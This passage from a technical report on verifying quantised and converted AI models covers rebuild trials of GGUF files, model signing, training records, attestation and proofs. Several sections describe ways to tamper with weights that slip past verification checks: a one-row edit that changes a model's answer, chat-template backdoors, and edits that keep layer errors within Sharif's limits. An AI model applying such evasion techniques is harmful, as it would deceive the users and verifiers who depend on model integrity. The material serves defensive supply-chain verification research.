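The figure of 148 is an upper limit. When a repository held a fine-tuned model, Liu and Tsai gave the repository credit if the parent model's weights were public, although nobody can rebuild the fine-tuned file from those. Both this figure and the stricter 111 may also be too high because llama.cpp has an option to leave the imatrix out of the metadata. They would have counted a file made with that option as having used no imatrix.

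The zero count is partly due to the format, since GGUF has no standard place for the build environment. The search of the model cards is more informative, because publishers can write anything in them. Liu and Tsai scanned all 198 cards and checked every match by hand. Of the 19 cards that named a llama.cpp release, 18 came from two publishers who used standard templates. One card gave some build settings, but none named the compiler, the processor used for quantisation or the fusion setting.

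Some publishers may disclose more elsewhere. IBM's public *gguf* repository, for example, describes an automated process for converting the company's Granite models. The configuration or logs of such a process could include the software and type of machine used. The census covered only file metadata and model cards, so it would have missed this information.

A missing record also matters less for some files. Of the 198 chosen files, 154 used formats with a scale search, where an unknown compiler setting could well change the bytes. The other 44 were 23 files in Q8_0 or a simpler four-bit format, eight unquantised files and 13 in custom or mixed formats. Liu and Tsai did not establish that the build environment affects these 44.

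Files with a score of zero may still be reproducible. A verifier can try the likely combinations of compiler and processor until one produces the published hash, and a match is convincing however the verifier found it. If none of them match, the result is harder to interpret without a record of the original build, because the verifier may have tried the wrong combinations.

### The rebuilding trial

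Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild the quantised files in four repositories from the census, all published by bartowski. Each repository contained the full-precision GGUF, the imatrix and two quantised files, in Q4_K_M and Q8_0. The model cards named the llama.cpp release. They hashed each array separately and left out the metadata, because the quantiser records the imatrix's file path on the publisher's computer there.

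The researchers did not reproduce any of the four Q4_K_M files when they used only the information on the model card. One missing input was the recipe, meaning the format of each array. For the Qwen3.5 models, bartowski had kept some arrays in FP32 and given others five, six or eight bits per weight. The standard Q4_K_M settings don't produce this mixture, although the name suggests they would. A verifier can, however, read the format of each array from the published file and pass the list to the quantiser.

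The other missing input was the fusion setting. The table shows how many arrays matched:

| File | Arrays in file | x86, card only | x86, with recipe | arm64, with recipe | arm64, with recipe and fusion off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |
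| Qwen3.5 0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

With the recipe and the right fusion setting, seven of the eight files matched completely on x86 and five on arm64. The x86 builds already left the operations unfused, so they needed no special setting for the Qwen3.5 files. The census had chosen three of the matching files to represent their repositories, so at least 3 of the 198 are reproducible by trial and error, but nobody has measured the rate for the rest.

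Two of the arm64 failures are harmless. In each, the only array that differed contained blocks of zeros. Such a block has a scale of zero, so the quantiser divides zero by zero, and the two types of processor turn the result into different codes. Multiplying either code by the scale gives zero, so the weights are equal even though the bytes differ.

The remaining failure, the Q4_K_M file of Qwen2.5 7B, came from an older llama.cpp release. That release compiles the quantiser for whatever instructions the build machine supports, so a verifier has more possible builds to try. Liu and Tsai tried six and matched at most 170 of the 339 arrays. A smaller Qwen2.5 model from the same release also failed, and four honest rebuilds of it produced three different results. The 7B model's Q8_0 file matched from the card alone despite the release's age.

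Two further tests suggest that the missing recipe is a common obstacle, at least for this publisher. None of the 23 quantised versions in the 0.8B repository matched when rebuilt from the format name alone, but all 23 matched on x86 once the researchers supplied the recipes. Supplying the recipe also raised the number of matching arrays from 263 to all 363 in an IBM Granite model that bartowski had quantised with a newer release.

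All of these files came from a publisher who discloses more than most, so the success rate can't be applied to the other 60 publishers in the census. The trial also covered only llama.cpp's quantiser, which runs on the CPU. Methods that quantise on a GPU, such as GPTQ and AWQ, may be harder to repeat.

Matching weights do not verify the whole GGUF file either. The trial left out the metadata that contains the chat template, and Liu and Tsai cite two studies in which researchers hid backdoors in chat templates without changing any weights. A verifier should also compare the template and vocabulary, and ignore only harmless entries such as the location of the imatrix. If the verifier takes the recipe from the published file, it may also contain malicious settings, which a rebuild can't detect.

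### Back to the original checkpoint

The trial started from bartowski's full-precision GGUF files, which are already conversions, so a verifier has to repeat that earlier conversion too in order to reach a signed checkpoint. Liu and Tsai did this for one model, Qwen2.5 1.5B. They converted the developer's checkpoint with the converter release named on the model card and got a file bit-identical to bartowski's. A newer converter produced the same weights with different metadata.

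The imatrix was harder to reproduce. For Qwen3.5 0.8B, the researchers had the same model, the same sample text and the stated llama.cpp release. Their imatrix had the right 186 entries and token counts, but none of the 186 sets of importance values matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005 per cent. When they quantised the model again with their own imatrix instead of the published one, 141 of the 335 arrays changed.

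Turning fusion off left the arm64 result unchanged, so fusion did not cause the difference. The publisher may have used a GPU, which would add the squares in a different order. llama.cpp's documentation recommends a GPU for this step because it is faster, but Liu and Tsai tested only CPUs. Whatever the cause, a training record that names the sample text would not be enough, and the publisher needs to keep the imatrix itself and record its hash.

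### Exact rebuilds of files that don't work

In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) used the original checkpoints to rebuild GGUF files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Patodiya had first tested 305 files on programming tasks and found seven that solved no more than 6 of 164 problems, although higher-bit versions of the same models worked.

Five of the seven could be rebuilt from freely available checkpoints. The four Qwen2.5-Coder 3B files matched Patodiya's rebuilds in all 434 arrays. A Phi-3.5 file matched in all 197 after Patodiya set 32 of them to a two-bit format in place of the three-bit one that the current llama.cpp gives them. Ollama's pages did not state the recipe for any of the files, so these matches are further evidence that GGUF files can be reproducible without a full record. It probably helped that none of the five used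 an imatrix, the input that Liu and Tsai could not recompute.

The exact matches also ruled out defective conversions as the cause of the failures. In the first version of the study, Patodiya had compared the files with another publisher's and called them defective, a verdict that Liu and Tsai cite. Patodiya withdrew it in the revised version because the files are faithful quantisations of the developers' weights. The models failed because the conversion method didn't suit them at so few bits.

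An imatrix repaired most of the Qwen files, at least in part:

| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B format | Problems solved without an imatrix, out of 164 | With Patodiya's imatrices |
|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 0 | 106–113 |
| Q3_K_M | 0 | 76–89 |
| Q3_K_L | 0 | 80–86 |

Ollama's four-bit file of the same model solved 132. A fourth low-bit format, Q3_K_S, stayed poor, solving no more than 30 under any calibration. Patodiya kept the weights, software and recipe fixed in these comparisons, so the imatrix made the difference. But the smaller 1.5B model still worked when quantised by the same method without an imatrix, so a developer can't judge a file from its recipe alone.

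A verifier who checked only hashes would have approved all five broken files. As with the Falcon-E exports, a successful rebuild confirmed how the publisher had made the file but not that the result was any good. A short functional test can catch some of the problems that hashes miss. Patodiya's has 15 programming tasks and takes about 30 seconds per file. It flagged all seven failures, and Patodiya rechecked 66 files that had passed and found none broken. The test covers only Python programming, and it is meant to detect models that barely work, not backdoors.

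### How honest variation can hide tampering

A verifier who can't reproduce the publisher's build may end up with a file in which a fraction of a per cent of the weights differ from the published ones. The compiler may have introduced the differences harmlessly, or someone may have tampered with the weights during conversion. Liu and Tsai tested whether the size and number of the differences could be used to distinguish these two causes. They assumed that the source model was not malicious, because a file rebuilt from a malicious model would also be malicious.

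They measured each change in standard deviations of the weights in the same array. Turning fusion on or off changed about 0.22 per cent of the weights in the Q4_K_M file, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. A tamperer who moves a weight to the next code usually changes it by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly twenty times as much. The researchers therefore counted the weights that changed by more than 0.1 standard deviations.

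The detection floor is the smallest amount of tampering that this count reliably detects. For Q4_K, the floor was 0.02 per cent of the weights when the verifier knew that honest files could differ only in the fusion setting on arm64. When the verifier had to allow for more environments, the floor rose to 0.2 per cent for random tampering. Up to 0.19 per cent of the weights differed by more than 0.1 standard deviations between some pairs of honest builds, so a verifier who wanted no false alarms had to accept that many.

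Even with a tolerance that low, a dishonest converter could have changed about two million of the test model's 1.1 billion Q4_K weights without detection. The researchers used six pairs of environments and one family of models. A verifier who had to allow for more environments would need a higher tolerance.

Counting changes would miss a few very large ones, so Liu and Tsai also checked the single largest change in the model. They then tried to evade both checks:

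| Tampering | Detected? |
|---|---|
| Random one-step changes to at least 0.2% of the weights | Yes |
| One weight moved as far as its format allows | Yes |
| Every block's scale raised by 0.5% | No, but perplexity rose by only 0.29% |
| One-step changes to the 0.43% of weights with the smallest steps | No, but the changes were small |
| One-step changes to the weights for a single word | No, and the model's answer changed |

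The last attack is the serious one. To choose its next word, a language model scores every word in its vocabulary. Each word has a row of weights, and the model multiplies each number in its internal state by the matching weight and adds up the products. An attacker who knows the internal state for a particular prompt can move each weight in a word's row in whichever direction raises that word's score. If the row had 1,000 weights and the numbers in the internal state had an average size of 1, moving each weight by 0.004 would add 4 to the score.

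In the test, the altered row made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". No weight moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations, so neither check found anything unusual. The attack worked on two of the three prompts the researchers report, and they didn't measure how the altered row affected other text. They also ran the altered weights in a full-precision version of the model, not in the quantised file. Despite these gaps, two successes are enough to show that the checks can't guarantee a file hasn't been tampered with.

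If all honest builds produced the same bytes, comparing hashes would expose even the attack on a single word. Liu and Tsai therefore base their proposed verification protocol on exact matches.

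## What model signatures and training records cover

To check a file by rebuilding it, a verifier needs the published file's hash and a list of the conversion's inputs, both from a trusted source. Developers have a working standard for signing a model's files, but the methods for signing a record of how they made those files are less mature.

### Signing a model's files together

A published model is usually a folder that contains weights, settings and, for a language model, a vocabulary. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a stable program for signing the whole folder (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). In June the signature format became a specification called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which works with any model format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac,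 Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts of OMS.

To sign a model, the program:

1. hashes every file in the folder
2. lists the files and their hashes in a manifest
3. signs the manifest
4. saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.

To verify the model, a user checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files again and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. If an ONNX model keeps its weights in an external file, the manifest covers that file too, so swapping the weights makes verification fail. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this check on one of IBM's Granite language models. The verification program reports a signature mismatch after the model's configuration file is deleted.

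Signing each file separately would be weaker because, as Red Hat points out, an attacker could combine validly signed files from different versions, such as new weights with an old configuration.

Developers can sign a model with an ordinary private key, with a certificate from their organisation, or through Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, they log in to an existing account and receive a certificate that ties their identity to the signature. The certificate soon expires, so they have no long-term key to steal. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that this helps a company notice if a rogue employee signs a model in its name. The log doesn't prevent such a signature, so someone has to monitor it.

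### What a successful check proves

A successful check proves that the files match the manifest and that a particular key or account signed it. Google (2025), which helped develop the program, says the purpose is to confirm that an application uses exactly the model its developers created. The check confirms this only if the developers sign the right files and the application loads them unchanged.

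*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It also recommends signing the model again at publication and verifying it just before loading.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue just before publication, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The worked example is a version of DashCamNet that NVIDIA had already pruned (made smaller by removing parts of the network) and exported to ONNX. The signature protects the pruned ONNX file but doesn't connect it to the original checkpoint.

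The signer may not be the organisation that trained the model. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* uses the language model Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained, as its example. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published those files, and anything it implies about Meta's training depends on trusting NVIDIA. The instructions also tell users to verify a freshly downloaded copy of the model, while NVIDIA's software uses a separate checksum to check the files it runs.

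Other products have adopted the format or the program behind it. Red Hat includes model signing in Trusted Artifact Signer 1.3.2 as a technology preview, an early version for testing (*Release Notes*). In June 2025, Sigstore announced a tool that checks model signatures in Kubernetes. NVIDIA now also uses OMS to sign "agent skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents (*Verify Signed Agent Skills*). These examples show that suppliers support signing, but not how often users check the signatures.

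Sigstore's *model-signing* program has changed little since its launch. In May 2026, the latest release was still version 1.1.1, from 10 October 2025.

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim gives a model's hash, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced it, and a property claim might give its score on a test. OMS signatures currently contain integrity claims, and its developers plan to add information about training data and hardware. CoSAI also wants developers to sign every derived model, including quantised ones, and to link its signature to those of the models it came from.

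A signed provenance claim can still be false. In CoSAI's approach, users decide whose claims to trust, and stop trusting a signer who turns out to have lied. The signature makes it hard for the signer to deny having made the claim.

### How a training record commits to a checkpoint

A training record is a provenance claim about a checkpoint. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that it cover:

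- the training data and how the developer sampled it
- the code and configuration
- the versions of the supporting software
- settings such as the learning rate and random seeds
- the type of processor
- the start and end times, a checksum of the logs, and the hashes of the output files.

If the developer substitutes another checkpoint after publishing the training record, the new checkpoint won't match the hash in the record. But the hash doesn't prevent the developer from training on one dataset and listing another.

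*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to detect lies about training and enforce rules on large training runs. Software built into the chips would occasionally record a hash of the weights held in memory. The developer would keep a training transcript containing the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints. Inspectors could then rerun short stretches of training from one checkpoint and check whether they reach the next.

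A dishonest developer might still invent a transcript that fits. The simplest way is to claim that the finished weights were the random starting values and that no training took place. Shavit suggested making developers generate the starting weights from a short seed with a public program, and record a hash of the data and settings before training starts. At that point they don't know the final weights, so they can't design a false history that leads to them. Shavit left a secure and efficient version of this scheme as an open problem.

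Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) made the idea more concrete in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They calculate the seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r).

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the pieces of training data, ∘ joins hashes end to end, and r is a number the developer chooses. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter of one document changes the seed, which gives unrelated starting weights and an unrelated data order. A developer therefore can't easily edit the dataset afterwards and still have a transcript that works.

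The second test checks for memorization. A language model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, then gradually loses this advantage. The verifier measures how much better the model predicts the listed passages than text it has never seen, and checks that the advantage jumps at the right checkpoint. With 1 per cent of the data, the new tests require about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training.

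That figure doesn't include repeating any training. In the main experiment, a small GPT-2 model had 18 stretches of training between checkpoints, so repeating one would take about another 6 per cent of the training compute. The tests also miss small additions to the data and small edits to the weights, either of which can plant a backdoor. They don't work for reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance.

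### Replaying training exactly

Choi and colleagues had to allow for small differences because repeated training runs rarely produce identical weights. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) argues that this rules out verifying training by comparing hashes. It suggests relying on signed evidence about the training process instead, and using hashes to check repeatable steps such as quantisation.

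Five months later, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) showed in *OPEN-1B* that training can be repeatable too. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can replay a single step, on an NVIDIA or Apple GPU or an ordinary processor, and get exactly the same bits. This required them to:

- add numbers in the same order on every processor
- turn off fused multiply-add, the setting that also made GGUF files differ between machines
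- treat extremely small numbers as zero, as Apple's GPUs do
- calculate each random number from the seed and its position, so that dividing the work differently doesn't change it
- fix the order of the training data, however many GPUs take part.

The fixed order of addition makes training slower. The whole run produces a single hash, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as definitive proof that the model was trained as declared. That claim is too strong unless people replay every step. Repeating the whole run on one machine isn't feasible, so the researchers want many volunteers to check different steps. A backdoor may need only a few pieces of data, and an attacker could put them in a step that nobody replays.

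Other recent methods avoid the need for exact replay:

| Method | How it checks training | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses* | Fingerprints of the model's behaviour, with occasional replay | Detection is a matter of probability |
| *OVIG* (2026) | Differences in gradients, the numbers that determine each update to the weights | It must tolerate some honest variation |
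| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) | A cryptographic proof that links hashes of the data, starting weights and final weights | It covers fine-tuning, not the original training |

Liu and Sharma tested their method on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The third method uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation was correct without revealing secret data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a similar system, ZkAudit, in which a developer proves that training on a hidden dataset produced the model, and auditors can then ask questions about the dataset and the model. According to *OVIG*, such proofs still require too much computation for routine training of large models.

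All of these methods can strengthen the evidence for a checkpoint, but a verifier with a converted file still needs evidence of what happened after training.

### A proposed chain from training data to output

In March 2026, Sharif (2026) proposed a format that continues past the checkpoint, in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*. It uses five signed records, each of which includes a hash of the one before:

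| Record | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Training data | One hash for the whole dataset, and claims about licences and screening |
| Model weights | A hash of the weights |
| Quantisation (optional) | Hashes of the weights before and after |
| Deployment | A hash of the deployed weights, details of the hardware, and a public key for signing outputs |
| Output | Hashes of the user's request and the model's answer |

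The dataset's hash comes from a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash is left. To prove that a document was in the dataset, the developer reveals only the hashes needed to recalculate the final hash. For Sharif's example of 15 million documents, this takes at most 24 hashes. The proof shows that the document was on the developer's list, but not that the model was trained on that document.

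The quantisation record matters most for conversion. It contains these fields:

| Field | Contents | Use to a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| attestation_type, version | The kind of record and its format version | Reading the record |
| source_model_id | The original model's name | Finding the model |
| source_weight_hash | A hash of the full-precision weights | Checking the starting point |
| source_weight_signature | The signature from the weights record | Seeing who signed the weights |
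| model_weight_attestation_hash | A hash of the weights record | Following the chain back |
| quantization_method | A name, such as gguf-q4_k_m | Choosing the standard settings |
| quantization_tool | The program's release | Finding its source code |
| quantization_tool_hash | A hash of the compiled program | Recognising an identical copy |
| quantized_hash | A hash of the finished file | Checking a rebuilt file |
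| layer_manifest | Each array's name, its hashes before and after, its largest error and its mean squared error | Finding which arrays differ |
| timestamp, issuer, signature | When the converter made the record, and who signed it | Holding someone responsible |

This is much more than most publishers disclose. None of the 198 GGUF repositories in the census recorded the build environment. If a rebuild fails, the array hashes would also show where the differences are.

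But a verifier often couldn't rebuild the file from this record. It has no field for calibration data, so it wouldn't identify the importance matrix that many GGUF files depend on. Liu and Tsai also point out that the hash of the quantisation program identifies the program without describing how to build an equivalent one. A verifier who can get an identical copy may be able to run it, but one with a different type of processor needs the compiler and its settings, including whether it fuses operations. The record has no field for these either.

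The method's name isn't enough either, because files named Q4_K_M can use different mixtures of formats. The record also leaves out the earlier conversion from the developer's checkpoint to a full-precision GGUF file.

### What the error limits would miss

Sharif suggests rejecting a quantised model if the errors in any layer are unusually large. This would catch severe damage, but an attacker can make changes that keep the errors in every layer within the normal range.

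Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart in one block of an array and 0.02 apart in another. Rounding alone can cause an error of up to 0.05 in the first block and 0.01 in the second. If an attacker moves a weight in the second block by one step, its error is at most 0.03. The largest error in the array could still be 0.05, from the first block, so the record would look the same. In an array of a million weights, the mean squared error would rise by less than a billionth.

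The limits would also miss the attack that Sharif cites to justify them. That attack does not tamper with the quantisation, so the errors are those of a normal conversion. Its reported success rate of 88.7 per cent matches the drop in secure code for the Llama model in *Mind the Gap*.

### Gaps in the chain and its status

Sharif's instructions for checking the full chain skip the quantisation record and go straight from the deployment record to the weights record. They also never compare the hash of the deployed weights with the hash in either earlier record. A deployment record could therefore point to a genuine weights record while listing different weights, and still pass every step. A verifier could add these comparisons, and a later version of the proposal could require them.

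The proposal has no record for exporting a model to ONNX or building a TensorRT engine. A company could put an engine's hash in the deployment record but would have nowhere to describe how it made the engine.

The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard. Anyone can submit this kind of working document to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It was due to expire on 2 October 2026. The first version appears to be the only one, so Sharif does not seem to have renewed it.

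The draft requires the ECDSA P-256 signature scheme, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Sharif planned to add newer schemes designed to resist such computers, including ML-DSA.

### In-toto, SLSA and ML-BOM

Developers could describe a conversion with a format already used for ordinary software, such as in-toto. A signed in-toto statement lists one or more files with their hashes and makes a claim about them. An OMS manifest is an in-toto statement, and *Attesting LLM Pipelines* uses the same format for training records.

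SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) includes a format for claims about how a build process made a file. For a TensorRT engine, a SLSA record could list the ONNX file and timing cache as inputs, and the TensorRT version and build options as parameters. CoSAI suggests hashing a model's whole manifest, so that a SLSA record can refer to a model with many files by that one hash.

CycloneDX ML-BOM lists a model's components and where they came from, but according to Sharif it provides no cryptographic verification of that history.

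Liu and Tsai examined whether these formats identify the inputs that a GGUF rebuild needs:

| Format | Calibration data | Build environment |
|---|---|---|
| OMS | Hashed if it is in the signed folder, but not linked to the file made from it | Not required |
| Sharif's draft | No field | The program's release and hash only |
| CycloneDX ML-BOM | Not required | Not required |
| SLSA | Can go in the list of inputs | Can go in the build parameters |

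SLSA has room for all the relevant entries, but a converter can leave them out and still produce a valid record. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend rules for quantisation that make these entries compulsory and define their contents. The same approach would suit ONNX and TensorRT, although the compulsory entries would differ. For example, an ONNX export may depend on the example input, and a TensorRT build may depend on the tactics.

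### Three hashes and two signers

Suppose a developer trains the small image classifier and a separate company converts it. Their three files have these hashes, invented and shortened to four digits:

| File | Hash | Signed record that names it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 3f9a | The developer's training record and the converter's conversion record |
| ONNX file | b61c | The converter's conversion record |
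| TensorRT engine | 52e7 | The converter's conversion record |

A customer who receives all three files and both records can check some of the claims:

| Claim | Customer's evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The files have these hashes | The customer's own calculation | Verified |
| The developer and converter signed the records | Valid signatures from keys the customer trusts | Verified |
| Both records refer to the same checkpoint | 3f9a appears in both | Verified |
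| The listed training produced 3f9a | The developer's word | Only asserted |
| Exporting 3f9a produced b61c | The converter's word | Only asserted |
| Building b61c produced 52e7 | The converter's word | Only asserted |

Now suppose the converter is dishonest and trains a different classifier with the same layers. The converter enters the hashes of the new ONNX file (8d04) and the new engine (e1f5) in the conversion record, but still names 3f9a as the source. All the earlier checks still pass. The developer's signature is genuine and the checkpoint's hash is correct, but the engine was not built from that checkpoint.

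With all three files, the customer could expose this particular fraud by comparing the weights. The classifier has no batch normalisation to fold, so an ONNX file exported from the checkpoint should contain the same 61,706 parameters. Exporting the checkpoint again and comparing file hashes would be less conclusive, because two exports of the same model can have different bytes. Checking that the engine was built from the ONNX file is harder still, because TensorRT may select different tactics when it rebuilds an engine from the same file.

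Many customers receive only the engine, so they can't make these comparisons. If someone else later proves that the engine came from different weights, the conversion record will at least show who made the false claim.

The developer could convert the model and sign the engine instead. The customer would then have one fewer company to trust, and the developer may have more to lose from a false claim. But the customer would still rely on the developer's word that the engine came from the signed checkpoint.

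## Ways to link a converted model to its training record

In the example with three hashes, the customer had only the converter's word that exporting checkpoint 3f9a produced ONNX file b61c, and that building b61c produced engine 52e7. Repeating the conversion can test those claims. The converter can also support them by running the conversion on hardware that signs a report of what happened, or by attaching a mathematical proof. Comparing the behaviour or internal calculations of the original and converted models gives weaker evidence but doesn't need the converter's help. Developers can also deploy a model in a way that leaves less of the conversion to check.

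### Repeating the conversion

Liu and Tsai propose a protocol for re-derivation based on reproducible builds, in which independent people compile the same source code and check that they get the same program. It has four steps:

1. The converter signs a manifest that lists the hash of the source weights, the settings, the calibration data, the build environment and other contents such as the vocabulary.
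2. Independent rebuilders repeat the conversion from the manifest and compare the hash of their result with that of the published file.
3. Each rebuilder signs a report of a match or mismatch and adds it to a public log, from which nobody can quietly remove an entry.
4. Users look up the results in the log instead of repeating the conversion themselves.

If an honest conversion always produces the same file, one hash comparison is enough to check the published file. A match means it is the file an honest converter would have made, and a mismatch means the converter changed the file or misreported an input. A single honest rebuilder can therefore expose a fraud, and additional rebuilders guard against mistakes and false reports.

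If honest conversions can produce three different files, the verifier can accept any of the three hashes, but it needs a complete list of the possible build environments. Without that list, a mismatch is inconclusive, as it was when Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild the smaller Qwen2.5 model.

Rebuilders need the source weights, so a company that keeps its weights secret can't use public rebuilders. Making a conversion repeatable can also take a lot of work. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers of the Debian operating system took twelve years to produce their first fully reproducible image. A model converter is much smaller than an operating system. For GGUF files, a program called ggufpacker already records the inputs and checks that different machines produce identical files. According to Liu and Tsai, ggufpacker can't do this for most older files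 in scale-search formats, because their publishers didn't turn off fused multiply-add.

### Checking only part of a file

A verifier could try to save work by repeating the conversion for only some of a file's blocks. The converter could publish a Merkle root for the file, which would let the verifier confirm that each requested block belongs to that file.

Suppose that the file has N blocks, an attacker has altered m of them, and the verifier checks k blocks at random. Write C(N, k) for the number of ways to choose k blocks from N. Of these choices, C(N − m, k) avoid every altered block, so the chance of catching at least one is

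P = 1 − C(N − m, k)/C(N, k).

With ten blocks, two of them altered, checking three gives 1 − 56/120, or about 53 per cent. In a large file, each altered block escapes with a probability of about 1 − k/N, so all m escape with a probability of about (1 − k/N)ᵐ. To reduce this to 1 per cent, the verifier needs to check about N(1 − 0.01^(1/m)) blocks. For a file with a million blocks:

| Altered blocks | Blocks to check for 99% detection |
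|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,600 |
| 100 | 45,000 |
| 10 | 369,000 |
| 1 | 990,000 |

Sampling therefore detects widespread damage well but is likely to miss small, targeted changes, which are the more serious threat. Liu and Tsai's attack on a single word changed one row of weights. If the row has about 1,000 weights and each block holds 256, the row spans about four blocks. The verifier would have to check 68 per cent of the file to have a 99 per cent chance of detecting the change.

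Checking only a sample of blocks also saves little data transfer. Liu and Tsai consider a model with 7 billion parameters, divided into 27 million blocks, 100 of which have been altered. Checking about 810,000 blocks would give at least a 95 per cent chance of detection, but the verifier might need 0.65 GB of hashes to authenticate those blocks. The verifier would also have to download all 14 GB of source weights, because an ordinary signed hash covers the whole checkpoint and can't authenticate part of it. Liu and Tsai recommend repeating the full conversion wherever it is reproducible.

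### Hardware that signs a record of the conversion

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a computer, often a whole virtual machine, that the computer's operator can't inspect or alter with ordinary software. The hardware hashes the software the TEE loads at launch, then signs a report, called an attestation, that contains this hash and any data the software supplies. A verifier checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's public key.

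Hugenroth and colleagues used a TEE to show which source code a program was built from. Their system starts an open-source machine image inside the TEE, downloads the source code and records its hash. It then builds the program and obtains an attestation covering the image, the source hash and the finished program. A public log stores the attestation.

The build runs in a sandbox inside the TEE because source code can contain build scripts that execute arbitrary commands. The TEE protects the recording software from the computer's operator but not from other code inside the same virtual machine. Without the sandbox, a malicious script could interfere with the record.

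This system added 42 seconds to the start of each build and made the build itself about 14 per cent longer, or up to 68 per cent longer with stronger sandboxes. It built large programs, including the Clang compiler, without changes to their source code. The build doesn't have to be repeatable, because the attestation concerns one particular run.

*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a similar system that also records the dependencies, tools and build environment. It writes them into a SLSA record and puts the record's hash in the attestation, so changing any entry afterwards would make verification fail. The machine image is reproducible, so a verifier can rebuild it from public source and confirm which software the TEE was running.

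A company can use attestation without publishing its model. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a version in which the source code, the settings and the finished program all stay private. The public report contains only their hashes and certifies that the hashed source, built under the hashed settings, produced the hashed program. For a model conversion, the "source" would be the signed checkpoint and the export code, and the settings would include any calibration data.

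Researchers have applied the same idea to machine learning, but no published example appears to cover an ONNX export or a TensorRT build. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) describes systems in which code inside a TEE hashes an operation's inputs and outputs and includes the hashes in the attestation.

Attestation would suit TensorRT in one respect, because the evidence would stay valid even if the builder picked different tactics in each build. But the builder times tactics on a GPU, so the hardware protection should cover the GPU too. Otherwise, the operator could at least distort the timings and influence which tactics the builder selects. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording how models are made, lists extending hardware security to specialised AI chips as future work.

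The customer has to trust the chip manufacturer and consider physical attacks. Arko and Asad exclude attacks by someone who can tamper with the machine's memory connections or open its chips. That is a significant gap if the converter owns the machine, since the converter is the party the customer wants to check. Using an independent cloud provider would help if the customer can confirm where the conversion ran.

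If a conversion is repeatable, Hugenroth and colleagues' approach can reduce this dependence on one manufacturer. Several TEEs from different manufacturers run the same build, and the verifier accepts the result only if all the hashes match. An attacker would then have to defeat every manufacturer's hardware to pass off an altered file.

Attestation also has the limits of re-derivation. As Liu and Tsai point out, it can show that an approved converter ran on particular inputs, but not that the converter's method is correct. A checkpoint designed to become harmful after quantisation would still pass attestation.

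### Mathematical proofs of a conversion

A cryptographic proof could show that a conversion was correct without special hardware or a rebuild. The closest published example is for ordinary software. In *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, Ron and Monperrus (2026) ran a small C compiler inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which executes a program and produces a proof that every instruction was followed correctly. The proof ties the compiler's identity and the source code's hash to the compiled output.

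They compiled 200 random programs and 52 files from two cryptography libraries. In tests on the library files, verification correctly failed whenever they replaced the compiler, changed the source or the output, or reused a proof for another program.

The median random program took 0.0092 seconds to compile normally and 79 seconds with a proof, about 8,600 times as long. Checking the proof took 50 seconds, enough time for a verifier with the same compiler to recompile the program thousands of times. Checking time grows slowly with program size, so proofs would compare better with rebuilding for long computations. But the largest proof was 114 MB for 83 KB of source code, and the weights of the small image classifier alone take up 247 KB.

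No published proof appears to cover the complete conversion of a model. Most cryptographic proofs in machine learning concern what happens afterwards, when the model answers a request:

| Work | What the proof covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) | Answers from a model that is already quantised | Whether the quantisation was correct |
| *NanoZK* (2026) | Answers from weights with a published hash | Where those weights came from |
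| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) | Answers from weights that the developer has committed to | Whether the commitment was computed correctly |
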